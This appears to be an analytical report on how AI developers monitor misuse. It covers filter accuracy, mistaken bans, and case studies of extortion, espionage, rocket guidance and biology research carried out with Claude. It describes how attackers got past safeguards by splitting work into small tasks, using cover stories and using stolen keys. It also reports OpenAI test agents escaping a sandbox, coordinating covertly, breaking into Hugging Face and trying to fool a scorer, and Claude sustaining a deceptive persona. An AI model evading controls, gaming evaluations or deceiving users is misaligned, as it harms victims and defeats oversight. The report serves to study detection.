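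Clio has been more clearly useful for checking the filters. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and compared the average rating in each group with the share that its classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

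### Why most flagged accounts are harmless

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, and 100 belong to people planning serious harm. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second review then keeps 95% of the real cases that reach it and 1% of the false alarms.

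| | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the filter | 90 | About 10,000 |
| After the second review | About 86 | About 100 |

Fewer than 1% of the accounts that the filter flags are dangerous. The second review raises that to 46%, but a developer who banned everyone left on the list would still ban more innocent people than guilty ones, so a human investigation has to follow.

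The example also shows why it is important to keep the filter's false-alarm rate low. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find nine more dangerous accounts, but if the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the filter would flag 90,000 more harmless ones. A developer with limited staff may reasonably accept a few more misses to avoid reviewing those accounts, though that is harder to justify if one of the missed accounts belongs to someone making a biological weapon.

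The second review's 1% is probably optimistic. The first filter flagged these harmless accounts because they closely resemble dangerous ones, and a similar second filter would flag many of them for the same reason. The finding that probes and classifiers make different mistakes is important for this reason.

Staff time is the most obvious cost. If people did the second review and spent half an hour on each of the 10,090 flagged accounts, it would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person. Each of the roughly 186 accounts left after that review would take much longer. The work also requires several kinds of specialist. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement, product design, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Computing is much cheaper. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so ten million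 would have cost roughly $5,000.

Searching for dangerous use also reduces customers' privacy. If people do the second review, they read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent customers to find 90 dangerous ones. An automated second review would reduce this to about 100 innocent customers, which makes it easier to defend. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it relaxes some of the tool's privacy protections. It keeps small groups, skips the final check for private information, and lets staff trace a result back to an account. Anthropic restricts those results to a small number of authorised employees, and only designated members of its Trust and Safety team may read the flagged conversations. It also takes no automatic action based on a Clio group alone.

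About 14 dangerous accounts still get through, ten of which the filter never flags. A developer can count false alarms by checking the flagged accounts, but it has no list of the dangerous accounts it missed. It may learn of one when an outsider reports the harm.

### How often do developers ban the wrong people?

The best public evidence on mistaken bans comes from appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans.

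In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and overturned 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 out of 36,000, or about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two half-year periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether the filters became less accurate as Anthropic banned more people or its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

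Most of the 11.4 million banned accounts probably had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks, because Anthropic also bans accounts that were created in countries where it does not offer Claude or that broke its terms of service in other ways.

By Anthropic's own judgement, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. The true number is probably higher, because around 96% of the banned accounts did not appeal. It is almost certainly below 1.2 million, which is roughly what it would be if the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts. A developer could narrow this range by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans and publishing the result.

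An appeal can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the user broke the rules. Madbaron (2026), who complained on OpenAI's forum in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, was told that support staff cannot reverse a ban or start another review once an appeal decision is final. Some mistakes are corrected without an appeal. OpenAI restored a number of wrongly suspended accounts within three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of a status notice from 5 June. Reversal figures may not include these accounts.

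Correct bans also cost money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It also told them that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A company in that position has a financial reason to be lenient, especially with large customers whose conduct is ambiguous.

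### What companies promise about new risks

A developer can neglect the search for unknown dangers more easily than the enforcement of known rules, because nobody can point to a danger it failed to look for. It could commit to this search in its safety framework. In December 2025 the research group SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores for most criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

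One criterion covers new risks that emerge after release. Half the score depends on whether the company has a process for finding them, and half on whether it would use what it finds to update its analysis of how harm could happen.

| Company | Score for monitoring new risks after release |
|---|---|
| Meta | 63% |
| Cohere, G42 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, NVIDIA, xAI | 5% |
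| Magic, Naver | 0% |

The median score is 7.5%. No company scored above 10% on a related criterion, searching for unknown risks before release, so the frameworks do not make up for the gap at that stage.

Meta led because it described regular workshops to think through new threats and promised to design new tests for any it identified. But its framework does not say how often the workshops will take place, and a new risk triggers the process only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. Cohere got half marks for looking for new risks, mostly security flaws, and no marks for acting on what it found. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, which is relevant to G42's score.

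Anthropic scored 5% even though it had published its work on Clio, a tool designed to find unforeseen uses, a year earlier. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. A company with a low score may therefore still be looking for new risks, but it has not promised to. It can stop whenever the work becomes expensive, and outsiders might never find out. The assessment used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

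### What monitoring still misses

Summaries of an account's history help a developer detect dangerous work that someone has split over many sessions, but only if the sessions belong to one account or the developer has linked the accounts. The summaries don't cover any part of the work done on another company's model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio might miss harm of this kind.

A developer can't search some customers' conversations because it doesn't keep them. Businesses can have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their conversations, and Clio leaves out trusted organisations with such agreements even when Anthropic runs it for safety. A filter that checks each message as it arrives could still work without stored data, but the developer can't look back. If it discovers a new kind of misuse in November and writes a rule for it, it can run the rule on the conversations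 it has kept from October, but not on those it has deleted. The developer is therefore likely to take longest to detect an unfamiliar danger where it keeps the least data. Many of these customers have good reasons for wanting their data deleted, including obligations to their own clients, so a developer's wish to keep more data won't be enough to close this gap.

Activity that looks legitimate is even harder to assess, because it often is legitimate. A security engineer testing her employer's network and a criminal attacking it may ask a model the same questions in the same words. Only the engineer has the network owner's permission, and the conversation may contain no evidence of it. Clio can identify what people are discussing, but Tamkin and colleagues note that it cannot establish their intentions or follow what they do afterwards. More accurate classifiers would not solve this, because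 the developer needs information from outside the conversation. It can get some of this by checking who customers are before giving them access to the strongest cyber abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's trusted testers.

Most of these methods also assume that the danger comes from the user. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* tested its probes on people misusing a model, and leaves open whether the probes would work on a model trying to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that oversight is getting more difficult as models solve hard problems while showing less of their reasoning.

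## What has monitoring found that release tests did not show?

Monitoring has mostly caught people misusing abilities that the developer already knew about. In the best-documented cyberattacks, Anthropic had tested its models for the relevant skills before release, but its safeguards failed to stop people from using those skills. A few cases come closer to a danger that nobody had tested for. In the clearest one, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets.

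### The extortion of 17 organisations

In June 2025 Anthropic identified a criminal who was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations and blackmail them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) counts at least 17 potential victims within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which included preferred methods of attack and a cover story about testing networks under official contracts. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access connections for weak points, helped with the break-ins and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes threatening to publish the stolen data. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. By the time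 Anthropic banned the accounts, the criminal had patient records, bank details, social security numbers and export-controlled documents.

The case study does not explain how Anthropic found the accounts. Afterwards, the company began building a classifier for this specific kind of activity and a second detection method, which suggests that its existing filters had not covered such activity properly.

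Anthropic did not say which model the criminal used. Its newest models in June were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and it had tested both for hacking ability before releasing them in May. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 exercises on web applications and two of four on networks of several machines. No earlier Claude model had solved a network exercise without help. Anthropic concluded that neither model had "catastrophically risky" cyber capabilities. Its safety framework contained no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no score could have triggered stronger safeguards.

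The conclusion may have been correct, because the assessment covered attacks that could damage a whole economy or a large increase in smaller attacks, and the extortion of 17 victims is neither. Anthropic did not consider the ability trivial, either. Its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, published in July 2025, described models as approaching human-level offensive ability in some scenarios.

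The assessment was a weaker guide to how well the safeguards would work. Anthropic had given the models 250 coding tasks, 150 of them plainly malicious and the rest borderline or harmless, and reported that its protections brought both models' safety scores close to 100%. A criminal who poses as an authorised tester and keeps going for a month is much harder to stop. In the extortion case, then, the safeguards failed to contain a known capability, although some of what Claude did, such as writing a frightening letter based on a company's accounts, took ordinary skills that no hacking test would measure.

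### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few break-ins.

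The operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. Software they built around Claude Code divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

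The pretence held up long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then the group had stolen data and had apparently passed its access to other teams, who could have kept using it without Claude.

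Anthropic's strongest model at the time was Opus 4.1, released in August. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* treats the model as a small improvement on Opus 4. Anthropic still had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it ran only some of its cyber tests. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 exercises, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

A test of Opus 4 had come closer to what the spies later did. Anthropic gave the model specialised attack tools designed by experts and had it attack three practice networks of 25 to 50 machines each. The model generally did better on all three than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic therefore knew that its models could attack networks when given tools like these. It wrote afterwards that it had expected such abilities to keep developing, but was surprised by how quickly they had done so at scale. This was again a known capability whose safeguard failed, but the release tests had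 given little indication of how far a determined group could take it.

### How the methods spread

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the espionage group's way of working had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same scaffolding.

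| Attacker | Use of Claude | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Searched for passwords and keys, including in 1.8 million Android apps, then helped with break-ins | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software provider, and over a terabyte from another company |
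| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Automated the search for unknown software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted; personal data of students and citizens taken |
| One French-speaking activist | Attacked political organisations and built a site for looking up their supporters by name | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on a technique new to defenders. AI changed how much work a few people could do. But some of that work was quite advanced, since the Chinese-speaking group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the activist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, to get into at least four sites. In its 2025 assessment of Claude 4, Anthropic had associated finding new flaws with its more serious threat model, in which a state with few resources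 starts to operate like a leading one.

Anthropic says the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but does not give versions, so outsiders cannot match most of these cases to a particular release assessment. The failures do resemble known ones, though. In one phishing and spyware operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less reliable when the attacker broke the work into small web-development jobs.

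Several attackers also used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call Claude. The activist used only stolen keys for a month. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate customer, so an account's history is much less useful as evidence of who is using it.

One large fraud involved a new use of an ordinary skill and needed no dangerous capability. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and a single conversation did not reveal the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few conversations, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning identified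 the harm, but Claude stayed in character. A release test can show that a model makes convincing conversation, but most products that rely on this skill are legitimate.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

A few striking cases cannot show whether misuse is getting worse overall. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure the trend using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample was not random. They summarised what each account had done and extracted 13,873 separate actions from the summaries.

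Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of these is missing. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so that an account still stands out when one component is zero or unknown.

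Suppose an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally produces a program that can spread between computers. To use invented numbers, the threat component is 0 because the user means no harm, and the other two are 0.9 out of 1. Multiplying the three gives 0, and nobody would look at the account. Adding them with equal weights gives (0 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 3 × 100 = 60. A criminal who has built working malware but not yet used it on anyone would also score zero under multiplication. The drawback of adding is that the score indicates how much attention an account deserves, not whether an attack will succeed.

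The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they found that what people asked Claude to do also changed. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, which suggests that more attackers were using Claude after they had already broken in.

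Those changes are small compared with the jump in the share of riskier accounts. Many accounts may have scored just below the boundary for medium risk, and a modest rise in the average would then have moved many of them above it. The share could also have risen partly because investigators recorded more detail about serious cases as the year went on. The trend is plausible, but it doesn't show that attackers became 1.7 times as dangerous.

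The study is more convincing in showing that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor sign of danger. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The number also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group stood out because its scaffolding linked the steps of an attack with little human input, and the catalogue had no entry for that. A filter based only on known techniques could therefore rank the most dangerous attacker in the study alongside dozens of mediocre ones.

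### Rockets and drones

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. Anthropic did not name the group, but Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia.

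The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding the software's purpose and splitting the work across sessions. It then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed.

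Anthropic found the activity through its own investigations into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. It has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. However, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could still use the toolkit after the bans.

Of the main cases, this is the closest to an unmeasured capability. The dangerous-capability tests for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, but not rockets or drones. Anthropic knew that Claude could write complicated software, and its rules already prohibited weapons development. But it had not measured in those tests how much this general skill would help someone build a guided weapon.

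Anthropic published such measurements alongside the cases. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which a model writes software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. After each launch, the model receives the camera footage and flight data, revises its code and tries again, up to 12 times. The table gives the share of launches that hit the target.

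| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

In the simulations, no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes real weapons fail. Anthropic uses the misuse cases as evidence that the threat is real and the simulations to track how quickly models are improving. The two complement each other well, but the misuse had to happen first. Waiting for misuse would be a poor way to learn about a weapon that could kill thousands of people the first time someone used it.

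Anthropic also introduced classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and powerful explosives. They should help detect requests for guidance code, but they will probably help less with cases like that of one of the Russian users, who appeared to be buying restricted goods for military customers through intermediaries in other countries. His requests for price quotes and tender documents looked routine.

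### Biology and the problem of intent

The report's biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that might also help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not say that any of them intended harm.

Some of this research used older models with lighter safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic's tests found that models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research, so the company designed their safeguards mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It released Sonnet 4 under a less strict safety standard than Opus 4, a model from the same generation. Anthropic can no longer say that its current models, which can assist with many complex research tasks, are well below the level of meaningfully helping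 experts. It therefore restricts a much wider range of biology on recent models, notably Claude Fable 5.

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it with two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. If that is right, the earlier assessment of Sonnet 4 was sound, and the stronger models' filters greatly reduced the help the researcher could get. But the filters did not stop the researcher from exchanging thousands of messages with Claude about a potential pandemic virus.

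Another case began that month when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The application looked civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

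Anthropic blocked the original request and banned the accounts, but the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the task as fixing unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

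The filters did not block the main work in the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The application proposed research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Opus 5 had protections against biological misuse, but the proposal focused on weakening a virus, and the filter did not block it. Findings from the research could also help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

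The last two cases involved the design of toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic says its filter allowed most of this work intentionally, because the filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One of the researchers asked Claude to be vague about which substances were involved in progress reports to a national research programme. That is suspicious, although a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished work.

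These five cases do not fit well into the categories used for the cyberattacks. Claude mostly gave ordinary scientific help, such as analysing data and drafting applications, in a setting that might have been dangerous. The clearest failure was in the controls on who could use Claude. The biological filters worked on the requests they were built to block, but much of the research fell outside their scope.

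Anthropic could not determine what the scientists intended, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. Asking them might not have helped, because people working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose. According to the report, most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that their work was basic or defensive research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

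Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that researchers linked to such states routinely evade its controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses, and that the cases in the report are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, went further and described the cases as involving "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which the published evidence does not establish.

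### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI and Google described less dramatic misuse in 2025. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google had concluded much the same about Gemini that January. By November, it had found experimental malware that used Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. It also described a program that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, which used a Chinese open-weight model to generate its commands. Google's records of Gemini use would not have revealed that program, because it did not use Gemini.

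OpenAI's conclusion is consistent with most of Anthropic's cyber cases, in which the techniques were familiar but the speed and scale had changed. Beyond that, the reports are hard to compare because Anthropic's most recent one came out almost a year after those 2025 reports, when models were much stronger, and because each company decides what to investigate and publish.

In 2026 Google also published a report on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. OpenAI had been raising the issue since early 2025. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer of the original model can see the copying while it happens, but not how people later use the copy, which does not inherit the original's safeguards.

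### How much did AI add?

All of these companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so they can show that a kind of misuse exists but not how common it is. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the cases, because it argues in its report that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which it would run itself. Some of the evidence has outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests' devices that Anthropic attributes to the suspected Russian spies.

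Reports of misuse leave out cases that nobody detected. Anthropic found only one of the reported cases, a distillation campaign, on its Fable and Mythos models. This may be because those models have stronger safeguards, because access to some of them was restricted, or because skilled attackers escaped notice. Similarly, a rise in reported cases could result from more misuse or from more investigators.

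Uplift is even harder to judge. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it can observe only what happened with AI. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 organisations. AI added at least four if he would have managed ten by hand in the same period, but at least 13 if he would have managed only one. Anthropic's investigators can make an informed guess based on his skills and on earlier attacks, but they have no control group.

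The share of the work a model does is a poor measure of how much it helped the attackers. Claude did most of the hands-on work in the 2025 espionage campaign, but its results included passwords that did not work and public information labelled as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them. Ordinary software had also automated parts of hacking long before then, so some of what Claude did would have needed little human labour without it.

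The answer also depends on the comparison. The activist might have achieved very little without any AI, but almost as much with another company's model. Comparing with no AI helps show whether AI in general is making attacks worse, while comparing with another model helps show what a developer can achieve by banning someone. In the chikungunya case, the platform could send the questions that Claude refused to a competitor's model, so the effect of Anthropic's ban depended partly on how much worse the competitor's answers were, which Anthropic could not measure from its own logs.

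## How long did recent incidents go unnoticed?

Company reports about criminals and spies often give the date the company caught them, but seldom the date of the first suspicious message. Several accidents from 2026 are better documented because AI companies were running the agents themselves and could review the logs.

The wait in such cases has three parts. Time to alert runs from the first suspicious act until a person learns of it, through an automatic alarm or by coming across it. Time to understanding runs from then until somebody works out what is happening. Time to action runs from that point until somebody stops the agents or warns the victim. The detection delay is the time to alert plus the time to understanding. Better filters shorten only the time to alert, so a company with excellent alarms can still lose weeks if the people who receive them misinterpret them, which is roughly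 what happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The attack was accidental, and no customer had requested it. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left out the classifiers that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

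The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | During training, one agent tries to get round the block on internet access, and another leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server | None recorded |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the server as a message board, and sees forbidden internet access | No halt recorded |
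| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows after heavy agent activity knocks out the server | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the server; OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it, then resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
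| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified AI agents | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
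| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare evidence and make the link; OpenAI blocks the evaluation |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

By 20 July, 73 days had passed since the first attempt to get round the internet block. About 18 of those days passed before the alert, and the other 55 came after an OpenAI team had seen agents misbehaving.

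The alarm on 27 June worked. The responders identified the right evaluation and saw that its agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they misjudged how much this mattered. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. A plausible reason is that a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff can explain away almost any alarm it sets off.

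An outage then forced the company to look again. In the timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI discovered the agents' coordination at this point, but by OpenAI's own account its staff had already seen the message board at least twice. On 5 and 6 July, staff closed the security holes that the agents had used and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or grasp why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. On-call staff had connected the board to the evaluation eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the people who could have kept the tests switched off. Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the rebuilt server went into service.

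*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's list of key events shows no alert between 5 and 19 July.

The difficulty of the tasks was another clue. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for another way to get a passing score, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board. A developer with too few people to watch every run could start with the runs in which an agent has been failing for hours.

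### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face had far less information because it didn't know about the test, but it caught the intrusion in about two and a half days. The agents first extracted internal information from its systems early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts and helped staff see that several weak signals were related.

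That connection could have come sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had combined them or raised their priority. The signals were also hard to pick out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

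The investigators then lost more time when they asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack records. The models' safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them.

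The damage was limited, although the agents had gained enough control to do much more. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests.

### How OpenAI made the link

OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face intrusion through an alert about a separate attack. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems set off the alert. Some of them got in with access keys that earlier agents had left behind, so the failure to notice the first attack made the second one easier. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

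Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and they quickly understood what had happened once they shared it. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI's first containment steps were fast. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the places where the agents had left messages, and cut off the research environment's outside connections. Finding every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

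Parts of the incident were understood even later, and the published accounts do not fully agree on why the agents broke in. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could pass off their solutions as honest. This difference matters in practice because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents trying to fool the scorer.

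The outside review also did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look at the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The dates of the earlier warnings and the decision to let the run continue therefore come only from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had little reason to invent these details, since they are embarrassing. In the same report it accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

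### From internal testing to public use

This incident does not show how long OpenAI would take to notice a customer's agents doing the same thing. OpenAI had unusual advantages here, since it owned the machines, kept records of the agents' reasoning, and could switch everything off. In other ways its position was worse than with a public product. It had long monitored some models' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), but had focused on its staff's use of coding agents more than on research runs.

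More narrowly, the 55 days show that people at a leading developer had many of the important facts and did not treat them as an emergency. The same mistake could also happen outside testing. A reviewer of a flagged customer account also has to decide whether strange activity is dangerous, usually with less information than OpenAI's responders had in June.

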